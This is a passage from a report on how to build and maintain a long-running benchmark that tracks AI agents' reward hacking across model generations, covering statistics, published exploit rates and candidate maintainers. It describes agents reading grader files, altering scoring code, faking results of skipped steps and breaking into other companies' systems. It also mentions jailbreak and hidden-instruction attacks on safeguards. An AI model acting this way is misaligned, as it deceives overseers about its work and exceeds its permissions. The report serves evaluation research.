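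Treating repeated or related runs as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a reading test with several questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. The same problem arises in a reward hacking test with twenty tasks built around the same planted file.

### Why the models should face the same tasks

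Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Some tasks tempt nearly every model and others tempt almost none. If two models face different tasks, one may get more of the tempting ones by chance. When they face the same tasks, the maintainers can look at the difference on each task, and this source of noise largely cancels out. Miller gives the formula:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

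The covariance is positive when the models tend to hack on the same tasks. At the earlier rates of 4% and 1%, with one run per task, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed from 421 to about 254 if the newer model hacks only on tasks where the older one also hacked. This is the best case, because no greater overlap is possible at these rates. If one model's hacking on a task doesn't predict the other's, pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. Pairing takes little extra work with a frozen test, since the archive already holds the older model's results on each task.

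The maintainers can also check the statistical method by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between the samples must come from chance, so a method with a 5% significance level should report a significant difference in about 5% of these comparisons. If it reports many more, the error bars are too small. The paper's method also resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of the same question aren't independent.

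### A benchmark with an easy and a hard tier

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is one of the few published tests that measure the same models at two levels of difficulty. Its four families of tasks are processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Each family has six steps, which the agent can do separately or in a chain. An automatic monitor checks the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, altering the scoring code or inventing the results of a skipped step.

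Thirteen models had exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model but a different kind of later training, and its rate was 0.6%. The benchmark can therefore reveal large differences between models, even though its easy tier can't separate the best ones.

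An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard variants, which have 2 to 10 times as much data.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All thirteen models had higher exploit rates on the hard variants, including the two Claude models that had no exploits on the standard tasks. This supports the caution in *EvilGenie* that hacking may move to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

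Some of the increase may come from extra decoys rather than from harder honest work. Thaman states that the available exploits are the same in both tiers, but the hard variants also contain more decoys, which the benchmark's security policy lists among the information an agent could exploit. The tiers of a frozen test should differ in only one way, so that a difference in results has a clear cause.

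The monitor may also have missed some hacks. Thaman audited it by reading 50 runs it had cleared and found no exploits. By the Wilson formula, up to 7.1% of cleared runs could still contain one, which is high compared with rates of 0% or 0.6%.

Exploit rates can also fall to near zero because the test environment has been hardened, as in Thaman's experiment. Restricting file access alone reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%, and stricter boundaries around the grader reduced it to 3.8%. Together with randomised outputs and checks on each step, these measures reduced it to 0.8%. The models were the same throughout, so the rate fell because the exploits had become harder to use, not because the models had become more honest. Sealing the planted exploits in a frozen test would produce a near-zero rate for the same reason.

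### Building tiers before the freeze

Maintainers can prepare for falling hack rates by including tasks too hard for today's models and exploits those models rarely find. Task difficulty mostly affects whether honest work fails, and how subtle an exploit is mostly affects whether the model finds it, so the two need to vary separately.

In a hypothetical example, an older model fails at 30% of easy tasks and 95% of hard ones, while a newer model fails at 2% and 70%. The older model finds 90% of obvious exploits and 5% of hidden ones, while the newer model finds 100% and 40%. When honest work fails, each model uses half the exploits it finds, so they have the same propensity to hack.

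| Tier | Older model's hack rate | Newer model's hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, obvious exploit | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| Easy task, hidden exploit | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard task, obvious exploit | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Hard task, hidden exploit | 2.4% | 14.0% |

A test with only the first tier would show hacking almost disappearing, while a test with only the fourth would show it rising nearly sixfold. The hacking rate changes least on the third tier, because both models find nearly all its exploits and usually fail to complete its tasks honestly. That makes the third tier the best of the four for comparing the models' propensity to hack. An even more capable model may complete most of these tasks honestly, and the maintainers would then need a tier with harder tasks.

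Changes are also much easier to detect when some tier has a moderate hack rate. Detecting a halving from 40% to 20% with 80% power takes about 79 independent runs per model, while detecting a halving from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a capability benchmark measures some levels of ability precisely and others poorly.

Thaman's hard variants are too easy for tracking reward hacking across model generations. They doubled the typical number of tool calls, yet the best models still hacked in under 2% of runs. A test that must last several generations needs a much wider range of difficulty, including tasks that no current model can finish.

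One option is to test models on longer chains of steps. In Thaman's results, hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, and Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. Part of the rise may come from longer chains having more opportunities to hack. If each step independently had a 1.7% chance of a hack, a five-step chain would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one, close to the 8.1% average that Thaman reports at that length. Added opportunities would explain a gradual rise but not a sudden one. The maintainers can separate the two effects by recording a result for every step.

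Roth and colleagues found that some of their planted bugs were much easier to discover than others in the same category, so designers shouldn't grade subtlety by intuition. Before the freeze, the maintainers can run a varied group of models and sort exploits by how often the models found them, based on the logs. If no current model finds an exploit, they can tell a model where it is and check that the exploit works. Runs where the model was told the location show only that the opportunity exists, so they shouldn't count toward the hack rate.

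Detecting a small change in hack rate for each of nine combinations of difficulty and subtlety would take thousands of tasks. A smaller plan is to run a few tasks from every tier on each new model and draw most of the tasks from tiers with moderate hack rates. The maintainers should write down the rule for choosing those tiers in advance and compare models only within a tier, because an average across tiers would depend on how many tasks came from each.

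### Replacing worn-out tasks

Tiers delay saturation but don't prevent it. When the maintainers eventually replace tasks, they need some overlap between the old and new sets, either models that run both or anchor tasks, which are old tasks kept unchanged in the new edition. Without overlap, they can't tell whether a change in the hack rate comes from the models or the tasks, a problem similar to the one NAEP had with its reading test.

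In an invented example, models A, B and C run both sets. A later model, D, runs only the new one.

| Model | Old set | New set | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.25 |
| B | 20% | 45% | 25 | 1.19 |
| C | 5% | 15% | 10 | 1.21 |
| D | not run | 10% | – | – |

The new set draws out more hacking from every model, but the change in percentage points varies from 10 to 30. Subtracting the average of about 22 points from D's 10% would give a negative rate. Converting the rates to logits avoids this problem. The logit of a rate *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds:

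logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The logit is 0 at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. On the logit scale, the three changes are nearly equal and average 1.22. The maintainers can then place D on the old scale in three steps.

1. Convert D's rate on the new set: logit(0.10) = −2.20.
2. Subtract the average shift: −2.20 − 1.22 = −3.41, allowing for rounding.
3. Convert back to a rate: 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.41) = 3.2%.

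On the old scale, the estimated hacking rate fell from 5% for C to about 3.2% for D. Comparing D's 10% directly with C's 5% would wrongly suggest that hacking had doubled. With 200 independent runs for each model on each set, the 95% interval for D's linked rate runs from about 1.8% to 5.5%, so D may not have improved on C.

The maintainers need to link the new set to the old one while some models still hack on the old set. A model that never does can't be used for the link, because its rate of 0% has no logit (the logarithm of zero is undefined). Replacing 0% with 1% gives a logit of −4.6, and replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice.

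Anchor tasks are particularly useful when the old models are no longer available. Suppose the old set in the example serves as the anchors, and C is retired before anyone writes the new tasks. B's result is 1.19 logits higher on the new tasks than on the anchors. Adding this difference, in logits, to C's archived result of 5% on the anchors gives an estimate of 14.7% on the new tasks, close to the 15% that a direct test would have shown.

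This works only if the anchors stay as tempting for new models as they were for old ones. Suppose B's developer had trained it against the anchors' exploits, cutting its hacking rate from 20% to 5% on the anchors but leaving it at 45% on the new tasks. The shift calculated from B alone would then be 2.74 logits instead of 1.19, which would make every later model look better. D's linked rate, for example, would drop from 3.3% to 0.7%.

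The maintainers should therefore choose anchors with several kinds of exploit, keep most of them private and check whether any anchor has moved differently from the rest. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a similar procedure to link capability benchmarks. It first fits the scale to the anchor benchmarks alone, so that sparse results from recent benchmarks can't distort the link between eras. Its ten anchors cover both eras and still distinguish between recent models. The paper then audits those anchors and refits the scale with a different set to see whether contamination affects the result.

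### When no single shift exists

Linking by a constant shift assumes that both sets measure the same tendency. Suppose A, B and C had scored 15%, 45% and 70% on the new set, which reverses their order. The changes would then be −1.33, 1.19 and 3.79 logits. The average would still be 1.22, because the six rates are the same and only their pairing has changed, so the calculation would still put D at 3.2%. But A's shift alone would put D at about 30%, and C's alone would put it at about 0.25%.

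In this example, the models rank differently on the new set, so no single shift can convert its rates to the old scale. This could happen if the old tasks mostly involved git history and the new ones involved copying a colleague's work. The maintainers should look at each model's shift before averaging. If the shifts differ by more than sampling error can explain, the maintainers should start a new series and say so.

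Linking can also fail when the order of the models barely changes, as Thaman's two tiers show. Moving to the hard variants raised the exploit rate by 0.6 to 0.8 logits for the seven models with standard rates above 3%, but by 1.5 to 1.9 logits for the four models with rates between 0% and 1%. Applying the first group's average shift to GPT-4o's 4.1% on the hard variants gives a predicted rate of about 2.1% on the standard ones, more than twice the measured 0.9%. The low rates are based on very few hacks, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, a link based on models that hack often may not work for models that rarely hack, which are the ones that matter once a test is nearly saturated.

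### How Epoch's index links capability benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a more developed version of the same idea. It combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, even though no model has taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The program estimates all three from the pattern of scores. For hack rates, *C* would stand for a model's tendency to hack and *D* for how strongly a set of tasks resists hacking.

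The main addition to the constant shift is a separate slope for each test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Separate slopes could help with results like Thaman's, where the shift between tiers depends on the starting rate. They couldn't help if the order of the models reversed between tiers, because the formula represents each model with a single number.

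This assumption works fairly well for capability. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation, though Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *Messier* (2026) reports that a simpler formula, fitted to individual tasks from a different collection of benchmarks, ranked models in much the same order as Epoch's index.

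There is much less reason to expect one number to describe reward hacking. GPT-6 Astra never tried to cheat in CheatBench's software tasks and always cheated in its menial computation tasks. Roth and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, advises against using one rate for different mechanisms, such as exploiting visible tests and manipulating the environment. The maintainers could instead link scores for each kind of exploit separately. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a related approach. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's score from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics.

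Epoch's data requirements would also cause problems at low hack rates. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment. Applied to hack rates, this rule would exclude the models that almost never cheat. Epoch also replaces scores of exactly 0% with 0.1% before fitting. This matters little for a model with many informative scores, but it could largely determine the result for a model with none.

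A linked scale is also harder to understand. Epoch sets the units of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that, to combine many benchmarks, the index gives up units that have a meaning outside it, such as task length. Converting the results of a hacking series back to the hack rate expected on the first edition avoids this problem.

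The maintainers should also be cautious about sudden turns in a linked series. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in capability. It usually detected an acceleration within a few months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A method for detecting a turn in reward hacking could produce similar false alarms, so the maintainers should test it on simulated data before announcing that a trend has reversed.

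### Whether harder tasks chase the hacking

One objection to adding harder tasks whenever models stop hacking is that anyone who searches long enough will find some task on which a model cheats. If the maintainers keep replacing tasks that models handle honestly with ones on which they cheat, the hack rate will never fall, even if models become far more trustworthy.

The objection is right about a test that reports only one overall rate, especially if the maintainers choose tasks because a new model hacked on them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hacking on each of 500 candidate tasks. The maintainers run it once on each and keep the 50 or so on which it hacked. The hack rate in those runs is 100%, but it would be about 10% in fresh runs on the same tasks. If models also differ in which tasks they tend to hack on, the selected tasks will be ones where this model is especially prone to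 hacking, and other models will look better than they should.

The maintainers can avoid this selection effect by choosing tasks based on how hard the honest work is and how visible the exploit is. They should measure both on models that won't appear in the comparison, and keep a task even if no model hacks it. Building the tiers before freezing the test also helps, because the maintainers can't yet know which tasks later models will hack.

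Fixed tiers also make improvement visible. If hacking disappears from the easy tier, that result holds whatever happens on the hard tier, where a rise would be a separate finding about harder work. Linking also lets a new test set show a fall in hacking, as it did for model D. Thaman argues that tests must get harder as models improve if they are to give meaningful assurance about safety, which is reasonable because people give more capable models more demanding work. But a series whose difficulty always keeps pace with the models measures how often they hack near the limit of their ability. Its hacking rate can stay level while hacking on any particular task becomes rarer, so the maintainers should publish it separately from the fixed-task series.

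The maintainers also need to limit how hard the tasks can get. Very long tasks with tiny budgets and a tempting exploit might make almost any model cheat, but users would learn little from them about the work they want done. The maintainers can base the top tier on the hardest work people are likely to delegate while the test is in use. If models eventually stop hacking in that tier too, over enough runs to rule out a rate that matters, the maintainers should report the low rate and leave the tasks as they are.

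## Why such testbeds are rare and who could maintain one

Comparing model generations on a fixed test requires someone to keep the test running for years, and almost nobody does this for reward hacking. The table covers nine tests that researchers and companies described between 2025 and December 2026.

| Test | Private tasks | Same tasks run on later models |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | None announced | None known |
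| EvilGenie | None announced | Two newer models added in May 2026 |
| Thaman | None announced | None known |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | None announced | None known |
| Roth and colleagues | None announced | None known |
| BaitBench | None announced, but every run gets fresh data | None known |
| CheatBench | None announced | None known, but two older models ran four kinds of task |
| Anthropic's coding tasks | All | Successive Claude models |
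| Gray Swan's tracker | Unclear | Too new |

The first seven are research benchmarks. None has a publicly announced pool of private tasks, and only *EvilGenie* is known to have added results from later models. Anthropic's set has both private tasks and results for successive models, but it covers only Claude and outsiders can't inspect it.

### New tests earn more credit than old ones

Researchers build their reputations on new work, and a rerun of someone else's test is hard to publish. Thaman, an independent researcher, published the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* at a leading machine-learning conference. The benchmark's tasks have honest solutions, which the paper presents as a difference from work such as *ImpossibleBench*.

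Phan and colleagues likewise note that the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* can lead a model to make a repair and openly report it, and that an earlier chess test left it unclear whether the model could use a chess engine. These are good reasons to design a better test, but each redesign also starts a new series with only one measurement. Prasad and colleagues call their three kinds of exploit a proof of concept, which is better suited to a paper than to a measurement meant to last for years.

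The evidence for this cause is indirect, because researchers rarely explain in their papers what they chose not to do. The field is also young. The oldest of the seven benchmarks dates from 2025, so some may yet become series. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, since newer models were available to add to *EvilGenie* within months.

Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that recent security incidents push him towards practical measurements in a shorter time frame, and perhaps towards deferring longer-term scientific understanding. That is a reasonable response to agents that break into other companies' systems, but maintaining a long-running series of tests requires time from the same people.

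A series is also slow to become useful, because it can't show a trend until it has covered at least two generations. Maintainers can shorten the wait by testing older models that are still available, as Phan and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Funders may also prefer new tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, both from early 2025. Two grants are weak evidence, especially as Epoch's general funding is much larger and can pay for either kind of work.

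### Owners of capability benchmarks close the exploits

People who measure capability see a reward hack as an error to remove, which is why Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to close loopholes and state clear rules in the prompt. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang similarly promises that the team will keep fixing bugs and adding tasks.

Repairs like these matter a great deal for capability scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. When METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who left the exploits open so that someone else could study reward hacking would publish a worse capability estimate.

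This cause is well supported, because benchmark owners state it as their policy. It explains why hack rates on SWE-bench or CVE-Bench can't easily form a series, but it doesn't apply to tests with planted exploits, because their owners have no reason to remove the exploits.

Owners can repair a benchmark and still keep a record of the old one. SWE-bench's repository stores the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. After someone discovered the git-history loophole, others could check those logs to see how much it had affected the rankings, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

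### What a series costs

A measurement can be cheap. *StealthBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks without being noticed, cost $345 for 771 runs on eight models. That is about 45 cents per run, including the cost of three judge models.

Longer tasks cost more to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) says that one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, costs up to thousands of dollars per model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests that this cost is partly why OSWorld's creators ran each model only once.

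Detecting a fall in the hack rate from 4% to 1% can take 1,263 runs per model. The table shows the cost of testing eight major models over two years with that many runs each, at *StealthBench*'s price per run and at the low and high ends of Thaman's range ($5 and $50 per run).

| Cost per run | One model | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| $0.45 | $570 | $4,500 |
| $5 | $6,300 | $51,000 |
| $50 | $63,000 | $505,000 |

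The totals leave out staff, a second harness and the reference models. Even so, the $600,000 that Epoch AI received for computing in July 2026 would cover the most expensive row. An individual would find that cost much harder to meet. Thaman's standard tests used 75 runs per model, and this plan needs about 17 times as many.

Costs may also rise from one generation to the next. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year on three benchmarks. The price per token fell, but the best models used far more tokens. If costs tripled every year, a $6,300 measurement would cost about $57,000 two years later.

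A reward hacking series needn't follow that curve. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test, and a fixed limit on tokens or actions helps control the cost. Old models don't always get cheaper, however. *The Price of Progress* found that some prices rose when cheap hosting services dropped a model, which is another reason for maintainers to run their reference models on their own machines.

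In some fields, writing secret tasks costs more than running them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a cybersecurity test built on unpublished vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test of reward hacking can avoid this expense by using ordinary office and programming tasks.

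### Access, and doubts about the measurement

Anyone can pay to test a released model through its public interface. But maintainers need an agreement with the developer to test a model before release, see its hidden reasoning, prevent the developer from storing the tasks, or retest a retired model.

These agreements are fragile. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with an unreleased model instead of weeks. Several groups may share one connection with capped usage, which would make it hard to finish 1,263 runs. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A maintainer can reduce this pressure by making the post-release measurement the official one and treating earlier access as a bonus.

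METR, ARC Prize and Epoch AI have all kept measuring capabilities despite recurring costs, closed models and a long wait for useful results. Those obstacles alone can't explain why ongoing measurements of reward hacking are so much rarer.

One obstacle specific to reward hacking is that leading evaluators doubt the value of propensity tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without permission. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, and drew more on real incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

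OpenAI's playbook is also cautious. It recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing models, which is the basic idea of a frozen test. But it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about propensity, because a harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour a model shows. These concerns are fair, but they also keep the organisations with the best access from investing in a test series that could show how serious the concerns are.

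Developers have little to gain from a series that might show their models getting worse. They do publish some unwelcome results, as OpenAI did for its GPT-6.2 models, but a fixed series would prevent them from choosing which tests to include after seeing the numbers.

Developers can use good results for marketing, so a public ranking might make them more willing to take part. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, iAfrica reports. The marketing incentive favours a ranking with an attractive current score, and it would weaken for any company whose rank fell.

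### How the possible maintainers compare

A maintainer needs to be independent of the companies it tests, have access to their models before and after release, and keep the tasks secret. It also needs stable funding and a good chance of still running the test in five or ten years. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Secrecy | Funding | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
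| Developers | Weak | Strong for their own models | Mixed | Strong | Strong |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| METR | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Mixed |
| Epoch AI | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Strong |
| ARC Prize | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Unclear | Mixed |
| Center for AI Safety | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Unclear | Mixed |
| Scale AI | Weak | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
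| Gray Swan | Weak | Strong | Unclear | Mixed | Untested |
| MLCommons | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |

### Developers

Developers can run any of their models at any time and hide the tasks from rivals, but it is harder to keep their own training teams from learning what the test measures.

Readers also depend on the developer to explain what its tests measure. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also clarified how a test with planted temptations related to training and to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Without those details, a reader couldn't judge whether good behaviour on the tests would carry over to new situations. OpenAI deserves credit for the revision, but an outside maintainer would have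 had to record this information before the first run.

A developer's series would still be a useful companion to an outside one, particularly for models that outsiders can no longer reach.

### Government institutes

The British and American institutes already have much of what a maintainer needs. CAISI has an archive of transcripts that it can re-evaluate when a new exploit appears. AISI has access and technical skill. According to OpenAI's playbook, when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a single attack that produced prohibited content for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

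Government bodies are also used to handling secrets, and they don't depend on developers for income. But developers give them access voluntarily, and both bodies work mainly on capabilities and security. An institute that ran a series of reward hacking tests would need to keep the planted exploits in those tasks while removing accidental ones from all its others, and it might have to explain this difference to its own staff.

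Politics is the larger risk, because public funding is stable only while the government of the day wants the work. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. A new minister could end a test series after three years, or an institute could delay an embarrassing result to protect its relationship with a developer.

### Non-profit organisations

METR comes closest to meeting all five criteria. It is funded by donations and has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

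No other outside group obviously matches METR's access to AI companies. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR also says its risk assessment can be repeated periodically, so it already expects to return to the same companies.

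Free credit makes an evaluator dependent on developers, even though it isn't a donation. At $50 per run, the credit for eight models would be worth about half a million dollars, and a developer could withdraw credit after a bad result. METR has enough money to pay for the series itself, which would remove this dependency.

METR's ability to keep a test pool secret is harder to rate. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Disclosing the incidents is a sign of openness, but the incidents also show that METR is a target, and a private test pool would give attackers one more thing to steal.

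The main doubt is whether METR wants to maintain such a testbed. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR puts the science of evaluation ahead of auditing and aims to produce methods that others can use. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* adds that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. Researchers with other job offers may not want to spend years rerunning one test.

Epoch AI has the opposite profile. It has experience maintaining datasets and correcting old results, and its funding looks secure for now because the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted it $22.7 million in October 2026. That funder accounts for about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount, so a change in its priorities could end the series.

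Epoch also does paid work for companies it would have to test. Its listed collaborators include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch discloses these ties and looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. After the dispute over FrontierMath, a reward-hacking test series at Epoch would need a contract that gives no developer any rights over the tasks.

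ARC Prize has the most experience keeping tasks private while testing closed models. But it replaces its benchmark about once a year, and a reward hacking series would require it to keep using old tasks long after they stopped being interesting as puzzles.

The Center for AI Safety has experience with reward hacking and already tracks one measure across model generations. Its Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects, and Mazeika told IT Brew that the best agents went from completing 2.5% of them to around a fifth in about a year. His team first noticed the shortcuts in that work, including an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. CheatBench itself is public, so the Center would have to write a private version to track reward hacking over the long term. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI and Scale AI. xAI's Grok 4.7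 scored worst of the nine agents on CheatBench, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

### Companies and a consortium

Scale AI has staff, money and a suitable method. For its audit, it read thousands of runs and checked every label. It also has experience with private tasks. Scale published 500 of the more than 1,010 prompts in *Fortress*, its test of whether models help with dangerous requests, and the leaderboard also uses a private set.

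But Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025, so it would be rating its customers and its largest shareholder. Scale also lists some of its leaderboards as "legacy". Retiring old rankings makes sense for a company that sells expertise on the newest models, but a series on reward hacking would become most valuable at about the age when such a company retires it.

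Gray Swan is the only candidate that has announced an ongoing public tracker of reward hacking across many developers. It says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

Gray Swan's income limits that independence. Its *Latest News* describes a platform "used by Anthropic, OpenAI, and Meta" and a $40 million investment round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. Gray Swan also sells evaluations to developers before they release a model, including scores that compare successive versions of a model with those of its competitors, according to its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Even if Gray Swan pays for a public test out of its own budget, it may still have a reason not to upset these customers.

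The results so far don't show whether these commercial ties affect scores. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both customers, had the seven best results for reward hacking. They may have earned those places, since Claude Opus 5.5 also had the lowest score on CheatBench. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking, and one of them was the worst at resisting hidden instructions, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time.

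Leakage may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If the tests that Gray Swan sells use the same scenarios or kinds of exploit as the tracker, a developer could pay for repeated measurements during training and fix the exploits it found. Its reward hacking rate on the public tracker would then fall, perhaps only for those exploits. To prevent this, Gray Swan could give the tracker its own staff and tasks, and let an outside auditor confirm the separation. It could also publish how much of its revenue comes from each developer it rates.

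MLCommons, an industry consortium, has run the MLPerf tests of AI hardware since 2018. It has rules for submissions and procedures for changing a test, and it keeps part of its AILuminate safety benchmark hidden. However, some of its members are large technology companies whose own models would be tested. Hardware makers benefit from catching each other's tricks, which helps keep MLPerf results trustworthy, but AI developers might all prefer an easier test of reward hacking.

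### What the commitments and laws of 2026 provide

Several new commitments could give a maintainer better access, but none of them was written for a repeated measurement of reward hacking.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes a related plan to have METR review cases where Claude models attacked outside systems during tests. METR has since published the work it did inside OpenAI and two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the latest on 5 November.

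This work shows that both companies will let outsiders in for weeks at a time. But it covered monitoring systems and written risk assessments, neither of which requires running the same tasks on each new model. An embedded evaluator would need written permission to do that, to test older models, and to publish the hack rate without the company's approval. Permission to publish matters because METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

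Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It reaches more developers than the embedded-evaluator pledges, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor might also check that a company has good controls without ever running a model.

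Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. By then, developers may have retired many of the models that a test series would need as its starting point. Audits also usually examine whether a company follows its safety procedures, and a company can follow them while its models cheat more often.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can use these powers when a developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. METR and Epoch already advise the EU's AI Office, so the Commission already knows experts it could ask.

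These powers suit investigations better than routine measurement. The Commission needs a legal reason to use them and has no duty to repeat an evaluation on the next model or to publish a hack rate. It could still help by adopting an existing test, so that any evaluation it carried out would add a data point to the series.

The American commitments also leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. This omission matters less because both release open-weight models, which a maintainer can download, store and run without permission.

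### Dividing the work

No candidate is strong on every criterion, so it makes sense to split the job. One body could write and hold the tasks, another could run them, and a third could audit the results. The holder then could not alter the results, and the runner could not replace an awkward task without the others noticing.

| Holds the tasks | Runs them | Audits | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
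| ARC Prize or Epoch AI | METR | University researchers | Developers can withdraw access |
| METR | UK AISI or US CAISI | University researchers | A government can stop the work or delay publication |
| A non-profit | Developers, watched by embedded evaluators | A government institute | The tasks enter the developers' buildings |
| MLCommons | Gray Swan or Scale AI | A non-profit | Companies under test help to pay for the test and govern it |

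The first arrangement is the easiest to start, since METR already has the access and the others have experience maintaining a private test. But it depends on a small group of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch AI, so if either donor withdrew, it could hurt both the holder and the runner.

If a government institute ran the tests, the series would have a different source of funding and a stronger position if a developer objected. Software needn't be an obstacle, because METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. The contract would have to set a publication date for each result before the institute runs the test, so that officials couldn't withhold a bad result indefinitely.

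Running the tasks inside the developers' own data centres would allow the earliest measurements, but it would make comparisons between companies less reliable because each company would have its own evaluator and computing setup. The evaluators would need to run the same open-weight reference model at every company before comparing anything else.

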